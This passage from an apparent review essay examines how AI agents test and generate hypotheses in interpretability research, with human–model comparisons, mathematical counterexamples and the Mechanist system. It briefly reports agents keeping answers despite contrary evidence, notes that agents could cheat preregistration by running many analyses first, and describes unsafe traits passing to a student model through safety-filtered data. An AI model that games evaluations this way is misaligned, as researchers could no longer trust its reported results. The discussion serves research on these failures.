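Testing an example that fits the guess can also be the right choice. Suppose the guess is "increasing numbers" but the rule is "even numbers that go up by two". The sequence 1, 5, 20 fits the guess but breaks the rule, so the answer is no and the guess is refuted. Trying 6, 4, 2, which contradicts the guess, would also get a no, but that wouldn't show that the guess is wrong. Psychologists raised this problem in 1987, and Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge it. Most of the hidden rules in their study were broad, however, so tests that contradicted the guess were usually more useful.

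Interpretability agents need to test both inputs that fit their label and inputs that don't. SAGE found that its label for contractions was too broad by trying words that fit it. Because of confirmation bias, MAIA ended up with a label that may have been too narrow. Only testing images that didn't fit the label could have shown this.

### A direct comparison with people

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models the same task. A machine switches on when certain objects are on it, and the participant has to find out which of four objects matter and whether the machine needs all of those or any one of them. The 16 possible sets of objects and two possible rules make 32 hypotheses. Each test can at best halve the number of remaining hypotheses, so even a perfect strategy can need five tests.

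The table shows how often participants who chose their own tests identified both the objects and the rule:

| Participant | All objects needed | Any one object enough |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
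| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The "all" rule is harder to identify because when the machine switches on with objects A and B together, either could be responsible alone. Only further tests can show that it needs both. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier evidence that language-model agents also have trouble with this rule, a weakness that resembles a known bias in adults. An interpretability agent faces the same problem when two components of a circuit are both necessary.

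GPT-5 did better than the average person on both rules, though the difference is somewhat uncertain because its 24 trials were four repetitions of six arrangements. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models did worse than the best people on the "all" rule, but they defined the best people as those with perfect scores, so no model could have been more accurate. All six models are now old, so the results don't show that current models would struggle.

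The study also tested people who proposed their own experiments but saw the results of someone else's. On the "all" rule, 12% of them identified the right objects, compared with 45% of people who only watched another person's experiments and 69% of those who ran their own. An agent whose code differs from its plan is in a similar position, because it interprets the results as if they came from the experiment it planned.

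In scientific tasks, agents often don't revise a conclusion after an experiment. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* classified the reasoning steps in a sample of runs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. In 53% of the runs, the agent stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a conclusion because of contrary evidence in only 26%, and ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in 7%. The study did not apply the same measures to human scientists.

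Zhang and Li found that agents could notice a problem and still keep their answer. After the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answers from biological datasets, Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit.

### Rival hypotheses

One proposed remedy is to make an agent consider alternatives to its hypothesis. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two sets of instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to choose a property of the last set of numbers and test a set with the opposite property. "Dual goal" asks it to find two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. Averaging their results gives these success rates:

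| Models | Ordinary instructions | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Both sets of instructions clearly helped the models that reasoned, but the dual goal seems to have made the others worse. Thinking in opposites also helped in finding which objects switch on a machine, raising Qwen3-32B's success rate with reasoning from 57% to 86%.

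Models can learn this habit through training. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had chosen when instructed to think in opposites. After training, the models did better on the number game without the instructions. They also improved on the machine task, though less than they had with the instructions. The smaller model also got better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics, solving 60% of the problems in a competition set within six attempts, up from 33%.

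Ranking rival hypotheses tests part of an explanation only if the rivals disagree about that part. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent traced a feature to informal French, all four of its revised hypotheses also mentioned technology or troubleshooting. None proposed that informal French alone was enough to activate the feature, so ranking them couldn't show whether the subject mattered. Measuring the feature's activation on informal French text about cooking would have tested this.

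### Predictions fixed in advance

Before HyVE runs any code, it states its prediction and what result would refute it, yet Khan and colleagues found that validation added little. Stating a prediction helps little if the rival hypotheses predict the same result. Requiring a prediction may still be better than leaving the procedure to the agent, since Claude Code often skipped interventions when it had no fixed procedure.

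A rule that predictions be fixed in advance is also harder to enforce for agents than for people. Scientists who preregister a study commit to their analysis before the data exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a language model is always available, so a researcher can try many analyses and then "preregister" the one that worked. It proposes committing to an analysis before the next model comes out.

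An interpretability agent has the same opportunity to cheat, because it can run the network at any time. Software could withhold each result until the agent has recorded a prediction, then test the final hypothesis on prompts it has never seen. This record would at least make changes visible. In Bai and colleagues' study, 23.3% of the projects failed the item that compares the plan with the code.

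### A separate checking agent

MechEvalAgent is the best evidence that a separate agent can find mistakes. Goodfire also used agents as critics during and after experiments, and in one case GPT-5 found an error in code by Claude Sonnet 4. Using a different model may help, because two copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same things.

Finding a mistake is useful only if the research agent responds sensibly. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* gives some reason to doubt that it will. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the software that organised the agent's work accounted for 1.5%. However, the study compared only two general-purpose ways of calling tools. Neither was designed to make an agent test rival hypotheses or answer a critic, so the 1.5% doesn't show that such designs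 would fail.

An agent can also accept criticism too readily. In *Agon*, the agent that refined research ideas accepted every criticism without checking it, including criticism based on conflicts that didn't exist. After several rounds, its ideas had turned into safe, uninteresting proposals for benchmarks. Critics that read only the report would make this worse, since the versions of MechEvalAgent that couldn't run code rejected too much. A checking agent can therefore remove unusual hypotheses along with wrong ones, unless the research agent can defend the unusual ones with an experiment.

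## What widening the hypothesis space would mean

Even an agent that tests hypotheses very well will miss a mechanism it never proposes, so the range of hypotheses it considers matters as well as how it tests them.

An agent's hypothesis space is the set of mechanisms it could propose, together with its probability of proposing each one. The agent widens the space that researchers consider if it is likely to propose mechanisms that a human comparison group would rarely or never propose. Whether it does depends heavily on who is in that group.

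### Three claims about new hypotheses

Someone who says that an agent had a new idea could mean any of these:

- The idea is new to one researcher. A particular person working on the problem would not have proposed it.
- The idea is new to the literature. No published work contains it.
- The idea is hard for people to conceive. Competent people would rarely or never propose it, even with a reasonable amount of time.

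In the addition example, an agent could help a researcher who has only considered *a*+*b* by suggesting *b*+*c*, but so could any colleague. If an agent had suggested to Pîslar and colleagues in advance that a layer might represent different sums for different inputs, the idea would have been new to them. But they came up with it themselves once they saw their results, so it wasn't hard to think of.

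The absence of a hypothesis from the literature means little in interpretability. Most components in most networks have no published analysis, so almost any correct description of one is new. Researchers also tend not to publish ideas they considered and dropped, so many people may already have had an idea that no paper mentions.

Showing that an idea is hard to conceive requires asking many people. If 50 researchers study a component and none of them proposes a certain mechanism, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of similar researchers would propose it. A replication test compares an agent with one research team, which is far too small a sample to show this.

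### Reaching rare ideas by repetition

If an agent proposes a mechanism with probability *q* on each independent try, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| *q* | Chance in 10 tries | Chance in 2,000 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 86% | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001% | 0.2% | About 3 million |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | Never |

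Running an agent 2,000 times is affordable. HyVE's investigations cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit, so 2,000 of them would cost roughly $800 to $3,500. Asking only for hypotheses would cost less.

Lower cost alone can therefore widen the hypothesis space. Suppose an agent is just as likely as an average researcher to propose any given idea, and both propose a certain mechanism once in a thousand tries. If ten researchers each look at the component once, there is a 1% chance that at least one of them proposes the mechanism. If the agent looks 2,000 times, the chance that it proposes the mechanism at least once is 86%.

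Repetition doesn't help if *q*, the chance that one try produces the idea, is zero. Language models give almost any text some positive probability, so an exact zero usually comes from how people run them. One common setting keeps only the most likely next tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%, and never produces the others. But a probability of one in a trillion is no better than zero in practice, and is hard to distinguish from it. If an idea fails to appear in 2,000 tries, this shows only that *q* is probably below 0.0015.

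The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. Suppose one model in ten proposes a particular mechanism on 1% of tries and the other nine never do. The average probability is still 0.001, but 2,000 tries with one randomly chosen model will succeed only about 10% of the time. Dividing the tries among ten randomly chosen models raises this to about 60%. Using several models helps here because the models differ, so the benefit in practice depends on how much real models differ.

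### How much models repeat themselves and each other

Early evidence on repetition was discouraging. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics in language processing. They showed it the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. They then compared the ideas using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic differed enough from all earlier ones to count as distinct, and by the end the model was producing almost no new ones.

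In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

These numbers are less striking than they look, because two answers to the same request will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that when two answers to the same request had different ideas, their similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 20–32% of cases. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times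 as often, so some repetition remains. But neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues also recorded what 750 answers from 15 newer models compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The other 36 comparisons were less common, and 23 of them appeared in fewer than seven answers each. Repetition can therefore turn up some unusual ideas, because their probabilities are small but not zero. However, most of the rare comparisons came from five models that tended to list several comparisons in one answer, and 26 of the 37 never appeared in an answer that gave only one. Asking an agent for a list of rival hypotheses, as SAGE and InterpAgent do, may therefore produce some that it would seldom give as its single best guess.

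Different models also propose similar scientific hypotheses. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes an experiment in which 12 models read about 100 papers in materials science and biology and proposed hypotheses to extend each one. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models contained 3.6. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Mixing models increased the number of distinct ideas by only about a fifth to a quarter.

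Better models may not be more independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of test results and 60% of the time in another. These rates were at least about double the baselines, and the more accurate models agreed with each other more.

None of this settles whether models widen the human hypothesis space. That depends on whether a model proposes ideas that people would not have had, however much or little its answers vary.

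### The argument from human priors

Some researchers expect agents mostly to repeat what people already think. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model's proposals come from human text, so it favours what people already believe.
2. People write the prompts and tools, which fix the terms in which an agent can describe a mechanism.
3. The scoring rewards explanations that people find plausible, so unusual ones don't survive.

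If all three are true, an agent will tend to propose and keep the mechanisms that people would have proposed anyway.

#### Human text and recombination

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that a model trained on published papers learns a field's consensus, and that later training on people's preferences narrows its ideas further. Having agents criticise and rank proposals doesn't solve this, because they can only choose among ideas the model has already produced. The paper gives the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern that was impossible for a crystal under accepted theory. It argues that a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have dismissed the pattern.

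But other scientists were hostile to Shechtman's finding for years, so the example also shows how strongly people hold on to a consensus. People learn from human text too, so the first premise can't by itself show that models have a narrower range of ideas than people do.

The usual reply is that a model can combine ideas that people have never put together. A field with 1,000 concepts has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three, and people have explored only a small share. *Agentic AI Scientists* accepts that models can connect separate fields, and compares this to how Claude Shannon combined probability theory with electrical engineering.

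Models do combine ideas often, perhaps too often. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers. They gave the titles and abstracts of these earlier works to nine models, which proposed new ideas. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas started from the need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the published ideas.

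In a closer comparison with two of the models, people were much more likely to replace one part of an existing method (9.1% of their ideas, against 0.9% of the models') or to separate two things that others had treated as one (2.3%, against 0.2%). Such distinctions matter in circuit analysis. Wang and colleagues, for instance, had to separate the identity of the repeated name in the IOI task from its position.

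Giving models more time to reason made the imbalance worse. With reasoning switched on, the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that started from a missing connection rose from 50% to 71%. The task may encourage such ideas, since models are given several papers and told to find gaps across them, although Chen and colleagues found that changing the wording made little difference. The study also compares each model with thousands of research teams whose ideas had passed peer review.

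The two models' ideas resembled each other (0.83) more than they resembled the published idea (0.72 and 0.78). So these models had a narrower range of ideas than people, and that range differed from the human one.

#### Prompts, tools and revision

The second premise fits many interpretability agents well. HyVE receives a list of components to explain, and people supply the categories that InterpAgent compares. The agents tested on FIND limited themselves further by starting with everyday words.

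Experiments can lead an agent to hypotheses it didn't start with, as when HyVE concluded that head 16.1 in Llama was a backup and not a main route. But a failed prediction shows only that the current hypothesis is wrong, and the same model, with the same tendencies, has to propose the replacement.

A social science study suggests this is a real limit. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 73 researchers and 25 models to predict which features of academic papers are associated with discussing racial or gender inequality, and to write theories explaining why. The participants then saw the results and revised their theories.

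The models changed their theories 42% more than the people did, but the models' theories stayed close to one another. A clustering algorithm put 92–100% of them into one dense group, both before and after the models saw the results. It put only 10–32% of the human theories into any group. People made larger revisions when their predictions had been worse, while the models showed no such pattern. These models revised a theory once, after seeing someone else's results, so an agent that runs many experiments of its own might do better.

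Li and colleagues also found a blind spot that people and models largely shared. The share of female authors was one of the strongest predictors that a paper would discuss racial inequality, but only 18 of the 98 participants picked it. Adding models to a group of people won't help much with an idea that both tend to miss.

#### Plausibility and prediction

The third premise concerns how people choose among proposals. In their 2024 study, Si and colleagues also asked 49 language-processing researchers for one idea each, and other experts rated these ideas and the model's without knowing which were which. The experts gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. But 37 of the 49 researchers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the researchers placed their ideas only in the top 43% of their past ideas.

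The model's advantage disappeared after people carried out the ideas. In the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent about 100 hours on each. New reviewers then rated the finished projects:

| Source of idea | Novelty before | Novelty after | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
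| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24 ideas) | 5.78 | 4.73 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Researchers (19 ideas) | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The study shows that the model's ideas were rated too highly before anyone had tried them. It doesn't show that the human ideas were better, because the differences between the final scores were not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The model dates from 2024, but untested ideas are hard to judge whichever model produces them.

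Raters can also favor the wrong qualities. In Li and colleagues' study, raters preferred the models' theories to the human ones. Theories with more causal steps and more words tended to get higher ratings, but their predictions were no more accurate.

Scoring a hypothesis by its predictions avoids this problem. A strange hypothesis that correctly predicts what happens when someone patches a component scores well whether or not anyone finds it plausible. Goworek and colleagues scored recovered Breakout programs this way.

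Scoring hypotheses by their predictions doesn't generate new ones on its own, but developers could also train a model by rewarding it for hypotheses that predict the results of interventions. This might make the model more likely to propose mechanisms that training on human text makes unlikely, which would weaken the first premise as well as the third. *Agentic AI Scientists* similarly suggests training models on simulations of physical systems.

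The argument gives good reasons to expect agents to favour familiar mechanisms. It doesn't show that unfamiliar ones have zero probability, and the calculation above shows how much that matters.

### Ideas that mathematicians missed

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that models can find what experts have missed. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map must be reversible, so two different inputs can never give the same output.

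In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. It turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map isn't reversible and the conjecture is false.

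Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample takes very little time to check but that a blind search would be very unlikely to find it. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a general map of the counterexample's degree has 360 adjustable coefficients, which would have to satisfy 1,329 equations.

The counterexample was new to the literature, but it is less clear whether it was hard for people to conceive. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, set out to find a route that needed no AI. No component of a reversible map can be a product of simpler polynomials, so he chose a component that is one, *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z*, and looked for two others that would keep the determinant constant. He made the simplest choice at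 each step and arrived at essentially the same map.

An expert could have worked out every step, but van den Essen knew that a counterexample existed and had seen its general form. He wrote that he had at first assumed a closely related approach was too much to hope for. It seems people could have had this idea but were very unlikely to pursue it.

The unit distance problem gives a clearer account of why people miss things. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists four things that a person would have needed to do:

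1. spend a lot of time on the problem
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it
3. think it worthwhile to extend Erdős's original construction to other number systems
4. know enough of a specialised branch of number theory to finish the argument

If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four, as the model did. Its proof also supports the reply about recombination, because it applied existing tools from number theory to a problem in geometry.

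*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, that arrived at the central construction of OpenAI's proof after 15 rounds of exploration. The idea was therefore not one model's lucky accident. However, the researchers chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, which is much easier than choosing a promising problem in advance.

How likely a model is to propose an idea also depends on what it has been told, and a single hint can help more than thousands of repeated tries. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes a prompt stating that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asking ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro whether a related conjecture might have a small counterexample. ChatGPT found one with four variables, and Claude Fable 5, after seeing it, found one with three.

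People usually provided such hints. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) notes that Alpöge's announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) observes that almost every striking result of the year began with a prompt from a serious mathematician, who knew which question to put to the model and could tell when it had been answered.

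Some teams also mix models to get more varied ideas. *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false* (2026) reports a counterexample that GPT and Claude models found working together. The researchers combined the models for this reason, but one success doesn't show how well either family would have done alone.

These examples are selected successes, and nobody knows how many attempts failed. Many are also counterexamples, which *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) describes as a particularly attractive target for AI because a single case is enough. But models have done other kinds of mathematics too. In July, an internal Claude model settled another long-standing question by proving that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure.

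The mathematical results refute the strong form of the argument from human priors, because models that learned from human text have proposed ideas that generations of experts missed. It is therefore reasonable to expect that such models could do the same for network mechanisms, but mathematics has an advantage that interpretability lacks.

### Checking a proof and checking a mechanism

Anyone can confirm the Jacobian counterexample with a short calculation. For a longer proof written in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. If a model makes 2,000 attempts and one is right, the checker will identify it, and the other 1,999 will have wasted only computing time.

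An experiment on a network is a weaker filter. Suppose one of 2,000 hypotheses is right, and an experiment passes 95% of right hypotheses and 5% of wrong ones. About 100 wrong hypotheses will pass, usually along with the right one. Three independent experiments would leave an average of 0.25 wrong hypotheses, and the right one would pass all three 86% of the time. But experiments are often not independent, because similar ablations tend to miss the same differences.

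Repeatedly proposing mechanisms is therefore only as useful as the tests that follow. An agent that proposes 2,000 mechanisms and tests each weakly could leave researchers worse off than one that proposes five and tests them well.

Interpretability has some advantages over other sciences. *Agentic AI Scientists* points out that a proof checker can return a result within seconds, whereas making a new material can take months. Interventions on a small network also take seconds, and researchers can repeat them exactly. Deciding what the results mean is harder. For instance, the IOI circuit achieves 87% of the full model's margin, but there is no rule for deciding whether that is enough to call the explanation correct.

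Proof checking also leaves people to judge whether the statement proved is the one intended. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs, one of them a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), that result was still in dispute four weeks later because the model had allegedly used a kind of group that the conjecture excludes. Lean can't settle the dispute, because it only checks that a proof establishes the statement it was given. Interpretability researchers face the same problem with every hypothesis, because an experiment may test something slightly different from what the hypothesis claims.

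Mathematicians can also accept a result before they understand it. The Jacobian counterexample was valid on the day it appeared. David Speyer found a geometric explanation within four days, and *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extended it to every higher dimension. Tao still had no fully satisfying geometric reason for one step, but that didn't cast doubt on the counterexample.

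The purpose of interpretability is to explain networks to people, so an agent that found a mechanism people could not readily conceive would also have to explain it well enough for them to use the idea on other networks. A hypothesis that nobody understands could still be useful if it correctly predicted the effects of interventions.

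## Agent proposals that departed from researchers' accounts

One way to find out whether agents widen the range of hypotheses is to examine the ideas credited to them. For each idea, it matters who proposed it, what people had already published, which intervention tested it, and whether anyone outside the team confirmed it.

In a small example, Haklay and colleagues' agent flagged the previous-token label for head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as doubtful, and people checked and confirmed the problem. But finding a fault in an old account is easier than proposing a mechanism nobody had considered. Two projects from the second half of 2026 are more ambitious candidates.

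### How Mechanist works

In August 2026, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, introduced a system that takes a research topic from a person and investigates how AI models work. It has four agents, which a coordinating program runs in turn:

1. The hypothesis agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
2. The experiment agent chooses the data, models and methods, does a small trial, and then runs the full experiment.
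3. The verification agent checks that the reported results come from completed experiments. It also tests whether the conclusions survive a change of method, dataset or model.
4. The iteration agent combines these checks with a separate review by GPT-5.4, then sends either the hypothesis or the experiment back for revision.

The loop ends when the conclusions hold up or the budget runs out. In the published case studies, all four agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7. HyVE received a list of components to explain, but Mechanist has to choose a behaviour and find the components itself.

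The hypothesis agent draws on a knowledge graph, a database that links about 13,000 papers and blog posts on network mechanisms by the component, behaviour and method they cover. The agent can search it for combinations of these that few people have studied. A second graph covers 43 million papers in 26 fields, including psychology and neuroscience. The experiment agent has a library of 32 methods, including the logit lens, ablation and activation patching. Each method comes with working code and notes on how it tends to fail.

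### Heads for facts and heads for beliefs

Mechanist's main case study is about how language models separate what is true from what someone believes. It used three kinds of question:

| Question | Example | Right answer | Is the answer in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | "The 2026 World Cup final is in" | New Jersey | No |
| Reality | "James believes the final is in Los Angeles. In reality, the final is in" | New Jersey | No |
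| Belief | "James believes the final is in Los Angeles. James thinks the final is in" | Los Angeles | Yes |

A model gets a question right if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 0.50.

Mechanist first looked for attention heads that mattered for the reality and belief questions. For each parameter, it calculated how steeply the log-probability of the right answer changes as the parameter changes, squared this slope, and averaged it over the questions. It then combined the scores within each head and excluded heads that mattered a lot for plain facts. Finally, it set the output of the remaining candidates to zero and measured accuracy again. These are the results for Pythia-1B, a small open language model:

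| Heads removed | Accuracy on reality questions | Accuracy on belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| L4.H1 (layer 4, head 1) | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| L7.H5, L9.H1 and L12.H1 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

Wang, Fang and colleagues say accuracy on reality questions remained at 0.71 without L4.H1. It probably fell slightly, since they report 0.78 for the intact model, but their criteria allowed a drop of up to 0.10. Removing random heads changed little, and neither ablation much harmed the model's predictions on ordinary text.

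Mechanist also studied versions of Pythia-1B saved during training. The model answered belief questions well by step 2,000 but learned to answer reality questions later and more gradually. Removing each set of heads hurt performance more as the model developed the corresponding ability.

The heads' roles were less clearly separated in other models. Mechanist found a single belief head in each of several OLMo and Qwen models, but it couldn't cleanly locate the heads in Pythia-410M. For reality questions in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B, it had to select the top 25 heads.

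### Belief or copying

The results might have a simpler explanation that doesn't require any of these heads to represent beliefs. The right answer to a belief question always appears in the prompt, and the right answer to a reality question never does. L4.H1 might therefore help copy an answer from the prompt, much as the name movers in the IOI circuit copy names, while the other three heads work against copying.

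This account predicts the results in the table just as well. Without L4.H1, accuracy on belief questions was 0.34, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing, so the model now chose the true answer about two-thirds of the time. Without the other three heads, it always chose the believed answer on belief questions and usually chose it on reality questions too. One would expect these results if removing L4.H1 weakened a tendency to copy and removing the other three heads strengthened it.

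The training results are inconclusive, since learning to repeat a phrase from the prompt is probably easier than learning to avoid repeating it. The small effect on ordinary text is some evidence that L4.H1 isn't a general copying head, but other heads could take over its role on that text, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2.

A prompt with no believer would help separate the two accounts, for example "In the film, the final is in Los Angeles. In the film, the final is in". Removing L4.H1 should lower accuracy only slightly on this prompt if the head deals with beliefs, but about as much as it did for James if the head copies. The random-head and ordinary-text controls can't distinguish the two accounts.

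Mechanist also used the heads to improve the models. A small classifier recognised the type of question, and Mechanist amplified the matching heads. Accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B, whereas an instruction in the prompt added at most 3.1. These gains are useful, but they don't rule out that the heads are copying heads, because amplifying a copying head on belief questions would also help. The largest gain came in Pythia-410M, the one model in which Mechanist had failed to locate the heads cleanly.

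It is also unclear how much of the idea came from the agent. Wang, Fang and colleagues credit Mechanist with defining the three kinds of question, but also write that research on human belief "motivated our distinction". Other researchers had already shown that language models confuse beliefs with facts, and psychologists had studied both kinds of error in people. The team has promised to release the requests it gave Mechanist, which should show how much people suggested.

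The location of the heads appears to be new to the literature, but so would a first analysis of almost any component. The tests on OLMo and Qwen extend the result to other models, but the same system ran them, so they aren't independent confirmation.

### Traits passed on through filtered data

Mechanist's most surprising finding describes a behaviour without identifying its mechanism. In subliminal learning, a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model's outputs even though they never mention it. For example, researchers had already found that a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that prefers owls comes to prefer owls. Mechanist tested whether a student could still acquire the teacher's trait when the training data seemed to favour the opposite one.

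In one experiment, a teacher model was trained to give unsafe laboratory advice, and a student model was trained on only those answers that GPT-4o classified as safe. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of safety questions that combined text with images, compared with 20.3% for the original model and 18.3% for a student whose teacher had no unsafe training. In a second experiment, the teacher was an image generator biased towards bananas. After a filter removed every picture it classified as a banana, about half of the remaining images showed apples. A student trained on them drew a banana 25.6% of the time when asked for its favourite fruit, compared with 2.5% for the original model.

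One answer that passed the filter in the laboratory experiment recommends keeping used needles in containers until a healthcare provider confirms how to dispose of them, but doesn't mention that the containers should be puncture-proof. If many answers had similar gaps, the student could have learned from slightly bad advice, which could explain the laboratory result. The banana result is harder to explain this way. The account of the laboratory experiment also gives two different starting models for the teacher, Qwen3.5-9B in the main text and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix. This matters because such experiments normally start the teacher and the student from the same model.

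In another case study, Mechanist amplified a feature in Evo2, a model of DNA sequences, so that the DNA it generated would encode proteins with more alpha helices, a type of spiral structure. The predicted share of this structure rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while amplifying a random feature did not increase it. Mechanist found the feature by searching existing descriptions, so this was a new use of a known interpretation.

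### Diversity as distance from a centre

Wang, Fang and colleagues also tried to measure the breadth of Mechanist's ideas directly. They compared it with Claude Code and with AI Scientist, an earlier system for automating machine-learning research. All three used Claude Opus 4.8, and each proposed 140 hypotheses in each of four areas. The researchers converted every hypothesis into an embedding *h*ᵢ, averaged the embeddings to find their centre *c*, and defined diversity as

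*D* = (1/*n*) Σ ‖*h*ᵢ − *c*‖

This is the average distance of the *n* hypotheses from their centre.

The diversity measure depends on how far a system's ideas lie from their centre, not on how many distinct ideas there are. Suppose that embeddings had only two coordinates. A system that proposed one idea 70 times at (−3, 0) and another 70 times at (3, 0) would have its centre at (0, 0) and a diversity of 3. A second system that proposed 140 different ideas spread evenly around a circle of radius 2 would have a diversity of only 2.

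Embeddings also reflect vocabulary and subject matter, which can vary without any change of mechanism. The claim that a head copies a word from earlier in the prompt could also be phrased as "retrieval from working memory" or "routing of a signal". These versions could have very different embeddings, although one experiment would test them all. Conversely, in the addition example, "this component stores *a*+*b*" and "this component stores *b*+*c*" describe different mechanisms in almost the same words, so their embeddings would probably be close together.

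When the researchers removed the knowledge graph, diversity fell and levelled off earlier as the number of hypotheses grew. The levelling off doesn't show that the system had run out of ideas, because it would happen even if every hypothesis were different. If hypotheses are independent draws from one fixed source, their average squared distance from the centre is proportional to 1 − 1/*n*, so diversity would rise by only about 5% between 10 hypotheses and 140.

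The drop in diversity is more informative, because it suggests that Claude's range was narrower without help and that the added range came from published work. Some of that added range may be only the vocabulary of other fields. The rest could still be valuable, because an interpretability researcher is unlikely to know the relevant findings in 43 million papers. An idea borrowed from psychology might be new to that researcher and to the interpretability literature, but people had already thought of its main part.

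GPT-5.6 Sol rated the novelty of ten hypotheses per area from each system and gave Mechanist's higher scores. The scores measured how far each hypothesis differed from existing work, so they can at best show that an idea is new to the literature. Ratings of untested ideas can also mislead, as Si and colleagues' follow-up showed.

Neither comparison included hypotheses written by researchers, so neither can show that Mechanist considers mechanisms that people would miss. A fairer measure of breadth would treat two hypotheses as different only if they imply different results for some intervention. Researchers could then count how many of an agent's hypotheses were absent from a large set written by people.

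### Reproducing claims from 16 papers

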